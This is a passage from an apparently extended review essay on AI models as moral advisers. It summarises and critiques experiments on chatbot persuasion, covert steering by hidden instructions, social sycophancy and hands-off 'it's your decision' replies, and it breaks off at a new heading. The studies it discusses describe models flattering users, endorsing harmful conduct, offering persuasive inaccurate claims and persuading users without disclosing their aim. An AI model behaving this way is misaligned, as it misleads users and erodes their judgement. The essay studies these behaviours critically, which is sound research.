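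The researchers estimated how much each model had changed support for a policy through its effect on participants' moral scores. They multiplied the model's effect on a score by the association between that score and support for the policy. For the deontological model, this "indirect effect" lowered people's intention to vote for each of the 11 policies by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The utilitarian model had no significant indirect effect on any of them. Lyu and colleagues think deontological reasoning makes people reluctant to endorse a change that might wrong someone, which would explain why the effect appeared across policies with such different political supporters.

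This indirect effect is weaker evidence than the shift in the dilemmas, because the researchers randomly assigned people's models but not their deontological scores. People who reject harm in dilemmas may be warier of new policies for other reasons. An indirect effect can also be significant when overall support has not changed, so this one does not show that the conversations turned people against the policies.

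### How strong is conversational persuasion, and does it last?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four much larger, preregistered experiments on political persuasion, with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with a language model or a human persuader, without being told which, and rated it again. In the first two, the models raised agreement by about 14 points more than a chat on a neutral topic did, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation.

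The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. It disappeared when the researchers restricted a model to messages of human length, sent at human speed. This restriction cut checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

These effects may not carry over to moral questions. Policy disputes also involve values, but a persuader can tell people many facts they have never heard. The user deciding whether to tell her friend about the affair already knows most of the facts the adviser could use, and the adviser knows only what she has told it. That makes it harder to flood her with claims, although the adviser could still fill the conversation with arguments or invent statistics about marriages that survive infidelity.

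The fourth experiment comes closer to a moral decision. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to a model instructed to explain what donations achieve gave 21 percentage points more of the bonus than a control group. Professional fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 points. Maier and colleagues, by contrast, found no increase in donations when they let the model decide what to say. The two studies used different charities and stakes, but they suggest that a model's instructions considerably affect how much people donate.

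The models' effect on policy attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new donation decision.

Persuasion on a moral issue can fade much faster. In *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to a short conversation with GPT-4o about transgender rights or to no conversation. The model adapted its arguments to the moral values each person had reported. Support rose by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations, depending on the measure, but the gains had shrunk substantially a week later.

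It is therefore unusual that the effect Lyu and colleagues found persisted. Their participants discussed 20 dilemmas instead of having one short conversation, which may have affected them more, and answering the same dilemmas again may have helped them repeat their earlier judgements. Results from single conversations may also understate the effect on someone who consults the same adviser every week, since each conversation could renew it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave this question to future research.

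### Reasons and undisclosed steering

An adviser can change someone's mind even when its aim is obvious. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, had 130 people in Japan judge two trolley dilemmas and then showed them arguments from ChatGPT against their own answers. Afterwards, 32 per cent changed sides in the switch version and 37 per cent in the footbridge version. Those who had been less confident were more likely to change, but general trust in AI made no clear difference. Everyone saw a counterargument, so it is unclear how many would have changed sides without one.

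Open disagreement of this kind is closer to what *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls rational persuasion, which has transparent goals and succeeds only if the evidence holds up to the person's own scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing people towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, but adds that researchers disagree about where to draw the line. The chatbot in the Hong Kong study falls between rational persuasion and manipulation, because it offered genuine considerations but concealed why it was offering them.

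*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) points out that neither concealment nor a lack of reasoning is enough to define manipulation. People often defer to others without conscious reasoning, for instance, and this is not usually manipulation. When a user changes their mind, it is therefore better to ask separately whether they found a reason they accept on reflection and whether they knew the adviser was trying to influence them.

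Suppose the adviser in the wedding example has secret instructions to get people to reveal affairs. It asks, "How would she feel if she found out later that you knew?" The user had not considered this, and it changes her mind. She could stand by this reason even after learning about the instructions, but she would have grounds to wonder what the adviser had left out. It might never have asked whether the friend already knew, or whether the fiancé was about to confess. Even if every reason she heard was sound, the selection could mislead her. Jurors also hear one-sided arguments, but they know the prosecutor is taking a side, and they hear from the defence.

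Telling users that an adviser aims to persuade them seems to weaken its influence but may not remove it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a July 2026 experiment in which people in the UK discussed political issues with a persuasive chatbot. The group that first saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal, was persuaded less. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) found that an explicit warning did not neutralise a chatbot's influence on what people chose to buy. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, its success rate fell by about 20 percentage points to 40.7 per cent, but users largely failed to detect its influence. A covert adviser may therefore be harder to guard against than an open one, even if it is less persuasive.

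A warning might lead people to dismiss good arguments along with bad ones, so less persuasion does not necessarily mean better thinking. A more informative test would show participants the considerations the adviser left out. For example, if a participant had lowered their rating of the manager from 8 to 6, researchers could show them the points the chatbot had raised with other people when arguing for a stricter judgment. If the participant weighed these points and stayed at 6, their view would not depend on which considerations the chatbot had selected. A return to 8 would mean they had changed their rating earlier because they had heard only one side.

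## What happens when the adviser takes the user's side?

Users tend to feel more in the right, and less willing to make amends, when an adviser approves of what they did than when it disapproves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found this in three experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They also found that language models endorse people's conduct much more often than other people do. The experiments did not measure how carefully participants thought, so the evidence that agreement harms reflection is indirect.

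### How often do models endorse the user?

Earlier research on sycophancy mostly tested whether models agree with false statements, such as the claim that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues instead studied "social sycophancy", in which a model affirms the user's actions, perspective or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If someone writes that they think they did something wrong, a model that replies "You did what's right for you" is disagreeing with them, but may still be telling them what they hoped to hear.

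The researchers tested 11 models between March and August 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation of assistants. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists two models from OpenAI (GPT-4o and GPT-5), three from Meta, two from Mistral, and one each from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7), Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash), DeepSeek and Qwen.

Each model answered three sets of prompts. The first contained 3,027 open-ended questions about personal matters, for which the researchers had human advice, mostly popular replies on Reddit. The second contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers picked posts where the verdict was that the poster was at fault. The third contained 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature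 onto a document.

The main measure was the "action endorsement rate", which is the percentage of replies that explicitly endorse the user's action, leaving out replies that take no explicit position. On the open-ended questions, the models' average rate was about 87 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for the human replies. The models cleared the poster of wrongdoing in 51 per cent of the Reddit conflicts and endorsed 47 per cent of the harmful actions.

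The 51 per cent figure could reflect either a bias towards users or poor judgement, because the models could only answer that the poster was or wasn't at fault, and random guessing would also have cleared about half of the posters. To tell which, we would need to know how often the same models blamed posters whom Redditors had cleared. The rate rose to 56 per cent when the researchers let the models reply freely, but that figure is ambiguous in the same way. The open-ended questions give clearer evidence, because the models sided with users there far more often than random guessing would have, and far more often than people did.

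### What does the 49 per cent mean?

The paper's abstract reports that the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", and journalists have interpreted this differently. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a relative difference, in which a model was 49 per cent more likely than a human to affirm the user's view. Mountain View Voice's *That's a great point* (2026) reports that the models affirmed users in around 50 per cent of the cases where humans did not.

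The figure of 49 is a difference in percentage points, and seems to be roughly the average of two gaps. On the open-ended questions, the models' rate of 87 per cent is 48 points above the human rate of 39 per cent, so the models endorsed users more than twice as often. On the Reddit conflicts, the gap is 51 points, but a relative difference cannot be calculated because the way the researchers chose the posts makes the human rate zero. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) also ties the figure to these two sets of prompts. Scientific American's wording therefore understates the difference, while Mountain View Voice's wording fits only the Reddit conflicts.

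The endorsement rate also leaves out most of what the models wrote. On the open-ended questions, between 57 and 86 per cent of each model's replies were neutral or endorsed the user only implicitly, and the researchers excluded them. They excluded 68 per cent of the human replies for the same reason. The counts that Cheng and colleagues published in the preprint make it possible to put the excluded replies back in:

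| Share of all replies to the open-ended questions | Humans | Average of the 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitly endorsed the user's action | 12% | 25% |
| Explicitly did not endorse it | 19% | 3% |
| Neutral or only implicitly endorsing | 68% | 72% |

The models endorsed users about twice as often as humans did and told them they were wrong about a sixth as often. Much of the gap therefore comes from the models criticising users less, which is closer to passive sycophancy than to flattery. These figures are rough, because GPT-4o sorted the replies and the finer categories were unreliable. Two human annotators agreed on only 49 per cent of replies when they used all four of the study's labels, but on 84 per cent when they only had to distinguish endorsement from its opposite.

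### What approval and disapproval did to people

In the first experiment, 804 people in the United States imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit conflicts. In one, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had a miscarriage. His sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the day. Redditors had blamed the poster in all four cases, but GPT-4o had not. Participants read either GPT-4o's original reply or a version rewritten to follow the Redditors' argument. They then wrote a message to the other person in the conflict.

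Afterwards, participants rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how right their behaviour had been and whether they should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to make amends. In the second experiment, they used the same conflicts with 801 people but told half of them that the reply came from another person.

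In the third and most realistic experiment, 800 participants each recalled a conflict from their own life and discussed it with one of two chatbots for eight turns. The researchers chose fairly minor conflicts in which either side could have a point, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party. Both chatbots were versions of GPT-4o instructed to be polite and empathic. One was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite, whatever the user had done.

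| Difference between approval and disapproval (95% confidence interval) | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or neutral tone | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) |
| Imagined conflict, human or AI label | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) |
| Own conflict, live conversation | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |

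These differences are large for a single reply or a short chat, and they went in the same direction each time. They were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about them and had already formed a view. The published percentages imply that, in the live conversations, the average rating for being in the right was about 4.2 after disapproval and 5.2 after approval, while willingness to make amends averaged about 4.9 and 4.4. On average, then, even people whose chatbot approved of everything leaned slightly towards making amends.

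Cheng and colleagues conclude that sycophancy makes people less willing to repair relationships, but the experiments cannot show whether the approving chatbot or the disapproving one caused the difference. Participants gave no ratings before the conversation, and no group spoke to a neutral adviser. Approval may have made people more pleased with themselves, disapproval may have made them more contrite, or both may have happened. The researchers say they had tried neutral replies, but that people often took them as approval.

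The researchers have good reason to treat the approving chatbot as realistic. When they gave ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 the same conversations to continue, both models endorsed users at close to the approving chatbot's rate. The study therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how people's judgements would have differed if an assistant of that period had been critical instead. But the critical chatbot is not a model of good advice. It showed no more judgement than the approving one, because it condemned people over conflicts that the researchers had chosen for their ambiguity.

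### Did agreement make people think less?

The paper describes participants as more convinced that they were right, and Stanford University quotes the paper's senior author, Dan Jurafsky, as saying that sycophancy makes users "more morally dogmatic". Neither description quite matches what the researchers measured. Participants rated how right their behaviour was, which shows their stance but not how confident they were in it.

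Steve Rathje and colleagues did ask about confidence, in three experiments on polarising political issues such as gun control, described in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*. They measured how extreme people's attitudes were and, separately, how certain people felt. They also found that flattering chatbots raised people's opinion of themselves.

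The best evidence about reflection in Cheng and colleagues' study comes from the chatbots' messages. In the live conversations, the approving chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10 per cent of its replies, while the disapproving one mentioned it much more often. The researchers suggest that this may be why people who talked to the approving chatbot were less willing to make amends. If the user in the wedding example has decided to say nothing, an adviser that praises her discretion has little reason to ask what her friend would want to know, and she may not think of it herself.

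This explanation is plausible, but it is about what the chatbots wrote, and the researchers did not report whether participants considered the other person's point of view. Participants who spoke to the critical chatbot might have understood why someone was hurt. They might also have accepted that they were wrong because the chatbot told them so several times, which would be moral deference. Either would make them more willing to apologise. Because the conflicts were ambiguous, some of these participants may have had little to apologise for.

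### Being kind without approving

People often want an adviser to be kind, and they can easily confuse kindness with taking their side. The first experiment varied the two separately. Each reply came in a neutral version and a friendly one, so some participants read a warm message saying they were in the wrong. For example, the friendly version of the criticism about the pregnancy announcement opened with "Hey there" and ended by assuring the reader that they would handle things better next time.

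Tone did not significantly affect how right participants felt or how willing they were to make amends, and it did not change the effect of approval. Cinoo Lee, a co-author of the paper, told Fortune (2026) that what matters is "what the AI tells you about your actions". The estimates are consistent with a modest effect of tone, up to about half a point on the rating of being in the right, but the effect of approval was about four times that size.

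This supports a distinction between validating feelings and validating conduct. An adviser validates a feeling by treating it as understandable, and validates conduct by judging that the action was right. "Of course you're dreading this conversation" validates the wedding guest's feelings, while "You're right to stay out of it" validates her conduct. An adviser could make the first remark and still tell her that she should speak up. In the live conversations, both chatbots were instructed to be empathic, yet they left people with quite different views of their own conduct.

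Users can easily mistake one kind of validation for the other. "You have every right to be angry" sounds like a remark about a feeling, but it implies that someone has wronged the user. Praise for a motive can have a similar effect. In an example from Stanford University, a user had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. When he asked whether this was wrong, a model called his actions "unconventional" and attributed them to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. The reply never said that he was right, but a reader could easily take it as approval. To avoid this, an adviser probably has to state its view of the conduct separately.

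Some users may be too upset to benefit from criticism until they have received some support. PsyPost's *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* reports that people felt less anger and frustration after venting to a chatbot than after writing in a journal. That is a benefit in itself, and a calmer person may also find it easier to consider someone else's point of view. However, anger sometimes helps people notice a real wrong, and the reported results cover how participants felt, not whether they judged their situation any better afterward.

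Support and rethinking can also go together. Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* describes a study that compared one session with Amanda, a relationship chatbot based on GPT-4o, with a writing task that asked people to look at a conflict differently. Both groups improved, so people evidently don't need an adviser to agree with them to feel better. Cheng and colleagues avoided distressing conflicts, so their results don't show how a very upset person would respond to criticism.

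### Why people prefer the adviser that agrees

In the live experiment, participants rated the approving chatbot's replies 0.46 points higher in quality than the disapproving chatbot's. They also rated themselves 0.61 points more likely to use the approving chatbot again for similar questions, and they trusted it more, both to be competent and to be honest and well-meaning. Participants in the experiments with imagined conflicts showed similar preferences.

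People presumably ask for advice partly to learn what they have missed, and an adviser that agrees with them is less likely to tell them. Users enjoy approval immediately but cannot easily notice a consideration that nobody has raised. Training on people's ratings, which Shapira and colleagues analysed, will therefore tend to favour the adviser that people enjoy over the one that would have made them reconsider.

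Still, the preference is weaker than the paper's language suggests. The published percentages imply average quality ratings of about 5.6 out of 7 for the approving chatbot and 5.1 for the disapproving one, and average intentions to return of about 5.3 and 4.7. Even after eight turns of being told that their behaviour was unacceptable, people rated the adviser well above the middle of the scale. Each participant used only one of the chatbots, so the study does not show which one they would have chosen after trying both. A fair critic that sometimes agreed with users might get higher ratings than the disapproving chatbot did.

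A friendly tone might help too. In the first experiment, it raised participants' trust in the critical reply's honesty and goodwill by about 0.4 points but did not do the same for the approving reply. The critical reply had lost 0.6 points of this trust by disagreeing, so a friendly tone would recover much of the loss. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that developers could make honest criticism more acceptable without weakening it.

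According to Stanford University, the researchers also found that telling a model to begin its reply with "wait a minute" was enough to make it more critical. This does not show that the criticism would be any good, and a model that merely finds fault more often could end up like the disapproving chatbot in the experiment.

It is unclear whether users can recognise sycophancy and so protect themselves from it. Stanford University reports that participants called both kinds of chatbot objective at the same rate, and infers that they could not tell when one was too agreeable. The evidence is thin. According to the preprint, it comes from participants' written impressions, and only 7 per cent of those who used the approving chatbot and 8 per cent of the others mentioned objectivity or fairness at all. We don't know what the rest thought about either.

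In the second experiment, participants rated how objective the adviser was, and approval had a larger effect on those who saw it as more objective. This could mean that seeming neutral makes flattery more persuasive. But participants could only rate the adviser after reading its reply, so some may have rated it as objective because it had already convinced them.

Participants who thought a reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it lower than those who thought a person had written it, but this belief made no significant difference to how the reply affected their judgements. Similarly, Landes, Francis and Everett had found that people rated their deliberately incompetent adviser badly but followed its advice anyway.

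### How far can we trust the comparison with people?

An adviser usually hears only the user's account of a conflict. The Redditors had read the same one-sided accounts as the models and still found fault with the posters, so missing information cannot by itself explain the gap between their judgments and the models'. People tend to describe their own conduct favourably, so a sensible adviser would allow for that and ask how the other person saw the conflict. The disapproving chatbot had also heard only one side, and its confident condemnation was no better founded than the other chatbot's praise.

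The human standard is open to more serious doubts. For the Reddit conflicts, the verdict was the forum's top comment, and popular comments on a forum for assigning blame may be harsher than most people's views. The human advice on the open-ended questions also came mainly from top-voted Reddit replies, with a small number from professional columnists. One human reply quoted in the preprint includes the words "You're deluded." A friend would probably be gentler, so comparing models with popular strangers online may overstate how much models differ from the people users would otherwise consult.

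Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their standard reflects one community's norms. They report that the results for the Reddit conflicts held when they used the judgements of paid online participants instead, so Reddit's severity is less likely to explain the whole difference. But the study's participants all lived in the United States, where people may expect a different level of candour from an adviser than people elsewhere do.

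These doubts about the standard affect the tests of the models more than the experiments. Participants in the live conversations discussed conflicts on which no forum had voted, and the difference between approval and disapproval does not depend on who was really at fault. Whether that difference was harmful does depend on who was at fault. If a participant had behaved reasonably towards a controlling partner, feeling less need to apologise would be an improvement.

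*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a comment later published in *Science*, accepts that the study's experiments establish a causal link between "model alignment strategies" and people's behaviour, but adds that questions about method and interpretation remain. The causal claim goes too far, because the researchers randomly varied the chatbot's instructions, not its training, and most of their results concern what people said they should do rather than how they behaved.

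The messages that participants wrote in the imagined conflicts are the closest measure of behaviour. After a disapproving reply, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent after an approving one. The difference is substantial, but the recipient was fictional and, according to the preprint, participants were asked to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong. In the live experiment, the other person was real, but the conflict was in the past and participants only rated their intentions. Some may have apologised long before the study, and others may have agreed that they should apologise but never done so.

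## Does an adviser that withholds judgement leave people freer to think?

An adviser that withholds judgement may not leave people freer to think, even though it cannot flatter them by agreeing with them. In *Feeling Right vs. Being Right* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants reported less open-minded thinking after talking to an adviser that withheld judgement than after talking to one that raised points on both sides. The experiment was small and its questionnaire favoured the second adviser, but interviews with the participants suggest why hearing "it's your decision" may do little to help someone decide.

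### Sycophancy without praise

The study starts from the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the favourable image of themselves that people present to others. In *Interaction Ritual*, Goffman (1967) explained that people in conversation usually protect each other's face as well as their own by letting each other's claims stand. He called this acceptance "working" rather than "real", because people often go along with judgements they don't share. They leave awkward facts unmentioned, or reply so vaguely that they spare the other person's feelings without helping that person.

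In *Politeness* (1987), Brown and Levinson developed the idea into a theory of polite speech that distinguishes positive face, the desire for approval, from negative face, the desire to act without interference. Ryu and colleagues derive a form of sycophancy from each. Active sycophancy protects the user's positive face by praising and agreeing with them. Passive sycophancy protects their negative face by withholding all disagreement and stressing that the decision is theirs alone. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), on relationship advice, notes that a model focused on the user's autonomy may avoid correcting them even when they are plainly mistaken.

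*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines sycophancy as the "excessive preservation" of a user's face. Deciding what counts as excessive is hard, because some face-saving is just good manners. An earlier version of the paper (2025) cites evidence that people are more likely to take polite advice, and describes hedging as harmful only when the situation calls for a firmer suggestion.

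Active sycophancy is easier to detect than the hands-off kind. Researchers can describe one conflict from each side and check whether a model tells both parties that they are in the right. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls this the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the two replies contradict each other. But a model can tell both parties that the decision is theirs without contradicting itself. Whether a hands-off reply is sycophantic depends on whether the user needed more from it.

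Replies that withhold judgement may also be common. Cheng, Yu and colleagues tested 11 models in 2025 and found that the models avoided direct guidance in 84 per cent of replies to open-ended requests for advice, compared with 21 per cent of human replies. Training may encourage this slightly. In three datasets that pair a preferred reply with a rejected one, 58 per cent of the preferred replies to requests for advice were indirect, compared with 54 per cent of the rejected ones. These figures cover much more than refusals to judge, because they also count vague or hedged suggestions as indirect.

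### Three advisers, one of them misleadingly named

Ryu and colleagues recruited 32 people in Korea aged 20 to 41, who had all used AI a fair amount, and later excluded one for engaging too little. The remaining 31 each discussed three dilemmas with GPT-4o, which used a different advice style for each. In one dilemma, the participant's close friend has drunkenly confessed to a hit-and-run that left a child in a wheelchair, and an innocent migrant worker who cannot afford a proper lawyer is on trial for it. Another closely resembles the wedding example, except that the participant has also promised to officiate. In the third, the participant's only sibling is homeless and hinting at suicide, and helping properly would use up the participant's own wedding savings.

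Participants chose between two options, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and opened the conversation by stating their choice and their reason. The researchers instructed the active adviser to assure participants that they had chosen correctly and to point out problems with the alternative. They told the passive adviser to act as an observer, avoid direct advice, and respect the participant's independent judgement.

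The researchers called their third style "neutral" and meant it as a baseline without sycophancy, but "challenging" might be a better name. They instructed the adviser to analyse the gains and losses of both options and, when necessary, to defend the option the participant had rejected so that the participant would reconsider. It therefore tended to argue against the participant's choice, as the persuasive chatbot in the Hong Kong study did, although it also discussed the merits of that choice.

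The published measurements show how the three advisers differed in practice:

| | Active | Passive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of praise or approval per message | 1.24 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Phrases leaving the decision to the user, per message | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Phrases contrasting the two sides, per message | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Participants' rating of active support (1 to 7) | 6.42 | 5.07 | 3.87 |
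| Participants' rating of judgement avoidance (1 to 7) | 3.07 | 4.36 | 3.26 |
| Average rise in confidence (points out of 100) | 9.0 | 8.4 | 4.7 |
| Score on the "dogmatism" questions (1 to 7, higher is less dogmatic) | 4.09 | 4.29 | 5.18 |

All three advisers, including the flattering one, used phrases such as "your judgement", and the differences in how often they did so were not significant (p = 0.171). So the experiment does not really test the effect of telling people that a decision is theirs. It is more useful as a comparison of the passive and neutral advisers. Both rarely praised the user's choice, to about the same degree, and they differed mainly in that the neutral one regularly set one side of the question against the other.

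### Choices, confidence and open-mindedness

Participants changed their choice in only 3 of 93 conversations (3.2 per cent). Even if all three changes followed conversations with the neutral adviser, fewer than one in ten of the participants who spoke to it changed their choice. By contrast, about a third of the older adults studied by Tamura and colleagues switched sides after ChatGPT argued against their answers to trolley problems. The neutral adviser may have been less persuasive because it also explained what was good about the participant's own choice.

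Asking participants to begin by defending their choice may have made them less willing to change it. Goffman observed that once someone takes a position in an encounter, everyone present builds on it, and it becomes awkward to abandon. Offering only two fixed options could also hide smaller changes, such as a decision to give the friend in the hit-and-run case a day to confess first. As with the donations Maier and colleagues measured, a stable decision does not show that the conversation had no effect.

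Participants' confidence rose with every advice style, nearly twice as much with the two sycophantic advisers as with the neutral one. Ryu and colleagues call this difference significant, but their text gives no test statistic, and the difference is only about four points out of 100. Every participant talked to an adviser before giving a second rating, so some of the increase may come from putting their reasons into words.

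The passive adviser raised participants' confidence almost as much as the active one, although it offered hardly any praise. This is some evidence against the idea that withholding judgement leaves a user's view unchanged. Participants also rated its support at 5.07 out of 7, well above the middle of the scale, so many of them seem to have felt that it was on their side.

The researchers measured open-mindedness with ten statements adapted from a questionnaire on actively open-minded thinking (AOT), grouped under "dogmatism", "fact resistance" and "liberalism" (here meaning openness to new possibilities). Participants scored significantly more open-minded with the neutral adviser on all three groups of statements. On dogmatism, the evidence for the neutral adviser's advantage was stronger in the comparison with the active adviser (p = 0.004) than with the passive one (p = 0.030).

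Ryu and colleagues conclude that sycophancy reduced open-minded thinking. But they measured it only after each conversation, so the neutral adviser may instead have increased it while the other two had no effect. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments similarly could not separate the effect of approval from that of disapproval.

The wording of the statements is a bigger problem. The original questionnaire asks about people's general attitudes, but the adapted statements all begin "In this conversation". Participants rated, for example, how far they had been able to learn from challenging questions and how far new information had led them to revise their thoughts. The researchers had instructed the neutral adviser to provide challenges and the active adviser to reinforce the participant's choice. A participant who was equally willing to reconsider in all three conditions would still have scored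 lower when the adviser gave them no reason to reconsider. The statistical evidence for a difference was strongest in the group of three statements that includes the one about challenging questions.

The dogmatism questions are less open to this objection. One is about whether participants considered that they might be wrong, which a person can do without prompting. The scores therefore suggest that people, by their own account, thought more about alternatives when the adviser raised them. They do not show that the neutral adviser made anyone more open-minded in general, or that the effect would last beyond the conversation.

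The study is also too small to show that active and passive sycophancy are equally harmful. Ryu and colleagues found no significant difference in open-mindedness between the two, but they calculated that with 31 participants they could reliably detect only medium-to-large effects. The passive adviser might still be noticeably better or worse than the active one.

The study does not establish whether an adviser that withholds judgement leaves people feeling more responsible for their decisions. Participants rated how far the final responsibility was theirs, whether they would bear the consequences, and whether they intended to rely on outside advice. Changes in these ratings did not differ significantly between the three advice styles (p = 0.051). The researchers take this as a sign that participants kept a consistent sense of agency, but they admit that the test had too little statistical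 power.

### Why people stopped deliberating

In interviews, participants explained why they had stopped considering alternatives. With the active adviser, many felt that their reasoning was already complete. One said that after a few exchanges there was "no need to talk anymore", and another said the adviser had made them focus only on the thought they had already chosen. Participants also found the praise comforting, and some had wanted reassurance that their choice was not wrong.

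Most participants found the passive adviser insincere. They wanted advice and felt that the adviser was avoiding giving it, so they saw little point in continuing. One wished that it would suggest a way of handling the situation instead of repeating that things could go either way. Others took its lack of judgement as tacit approval. One participant relaxed and felt able to "push forward with this decision", much as they might have after praise.

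Goffman's account helps explain how the same restraint could produce both reactions. People know that others often keep quiet out of politeness, so they have to guess what it means when an adviser doesn't object. The adviser may see nothing wrong, or it may have doubts but be too tactful or indifferent to mention them. Either way, participants learned nothing new about the dilemma.

The neutral adviser was less pleasant at first, and one participant complained that it "kept opposing" them. But several said that answering its objections had made their position more precise, and one found it most helpful to consider the people who would be harmed. Another compared the adviser to a real friend, who can tell you that your argument isn't convincing. Participants gained less confidence in this condition, but some of what they gained may therefore have been better founded.

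Participants gave these explanations themselves after trying all three styles, so they could probably tell that the researchers were comparing the styles. Some may have praised the challenging adviser because they thought they ought to value being challenged. The explanations are still more specific than the questionnaire scores and describe ways of ending a conversation that future experiments could look for in what people write.

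Participants who felt certain tended to want validation, while those who were unsure preferred the neutral adviser. One participant said that some comforting rationalisation makes a decision feel lighter once your mind is made up, but also valued the neutral adviser's questions for helping them reach their deeper thoughts.

It doesn't follow that an adviser should reassure everyone who sounds sure. Someone certain they should let the migrant worker stand trial may enjoy reassurance but badly need an objection. Someone who has spent weeks deciding to tell their friend about the affair, and now only needs the courage to do it, may gain little from hearing the case for silence again. Both would report high confidence, so to tell them apart an adviser would have to ask how each reached their decision.

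### "It's your decision" and help with deciding

Ryu and colleagues illustrate passive sycophancy with the reply "This is entirely your decision, and whatever you choose is valid." The first half is about who should decide, and in these dilemmas it is usually true. The second half is a moral judgement that both options are acceptable. In the hit-and-run case, it implies that it would be fine to let an innocent person be convicted. An adviser that gives this reply is therefore making a moral judgement, and a doubtful one.

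Even the first half does not help anyone decide. The wedding guest presumably knows that the choice is hers, but she may not have considered whether she could officiate while hiding what she saw. An adviser could raise this and still leave the decision to her. To respect her autonomy, the adviser must not pressure or deceive her, but it can mention things she would want to take into account.

Sometimes users also need certain information whichever option they favour. In the sibling dilemma, the hints at suicide need an urgent response whether or not the participant gives up the wedding savings. An adviser that said nothing about the situation out of respect for the participant's choice would omit its most important advice, which is to respond to those hints urgently.

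There are still good reasons to withhold a verdict. Studies by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues found that people tend to follow even a bare recommendation, so an adviser that doesn't give its own answer removes one opportunity for moral deference. The adviser may also know too little about the people involved to have a sound opinion. And a user who has already thought carefully may only want someone to listen. The adviser can withhold a verdict in all these cases without pretending that every choice is equally good or refusing to discuss the reasons when the user asks.

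The experiment suggests that, in one short conversation about a hypothetical dilemma, people report considering alternatives more when the adviser raises them than when it merely avoids judging. It is not evidence that challenging people leads to better decisions, or that repeated sycophantic conversations would narrow their thinking. A clearer test of "it's your decision" would separately vary whether the adviser says this and whether it offers considerations on both sides. If the considerations helped equally with and without the reminder, designers could respect users' autonomy while still giving them something to think about.

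## How can an adviser help someone think without settling the question?

An adviser can help someone think by identifying what is uncertain about their situation and giving them something to do about it, such as finding out a fact or considering a person they had overlooked. Several philosophers have proposed advisers like this. Such advisers suit questions with good reasons on both sides, such as whether to tell a friend about her fiancé's affair. They can fail people whose situation calls for a plain answer, so an adviser also has to judge how much of a question is open.

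### Missing facts and contested interpretations

In *Designing with Uncertainty*, Delacroix distinguishes epistemic from hermeneutic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is a gap in knowledge that more information or better methods could in principle fill. Hermeneutic uncertainty exists where people can legitimately interpret the same situation in different ways.

The wedding guest may not know whether the affair is over or whether her friend already suspects something. She could look into both questions, but even with the answers, she could still wonder whether silence would respect her friend's privacy or let her down.

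An adviser will give poor help if it treats every doubt as a missing fact, or every doubt as a matter of interpretation. In the first case, the guest may keep collecting evidence about the fiancé when her real difficulty is deciding what friendship requires. In the second, she may spend an evening on the meaning of loyalty when a mutual friend could have told her that the couple had already discussed the affair. The distinction isn't always sharp, though. Whether her friend would want to know is a question of fact, but the guest can hardly ask her without giving the secret away.

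Philosophers could also question whether hermeneutic uncertainty is a separate kind of uncertainty. Delacroix draws on John Rawls, who argued that reasonable people with the same information can reach different conclusions. But lasting disagreement does not show that both sides are right. Someone who believes that moral truths don't depend on anyone's opinion could say that the guest's question has one correct answer she hasn't found, which would make her uncertainty epistemic. An adviser doesn't need to resolve this, because on either view more facts about the affair may not settle the question, and the guest still has to weigh reasons.

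### Can a probability express the doubt?

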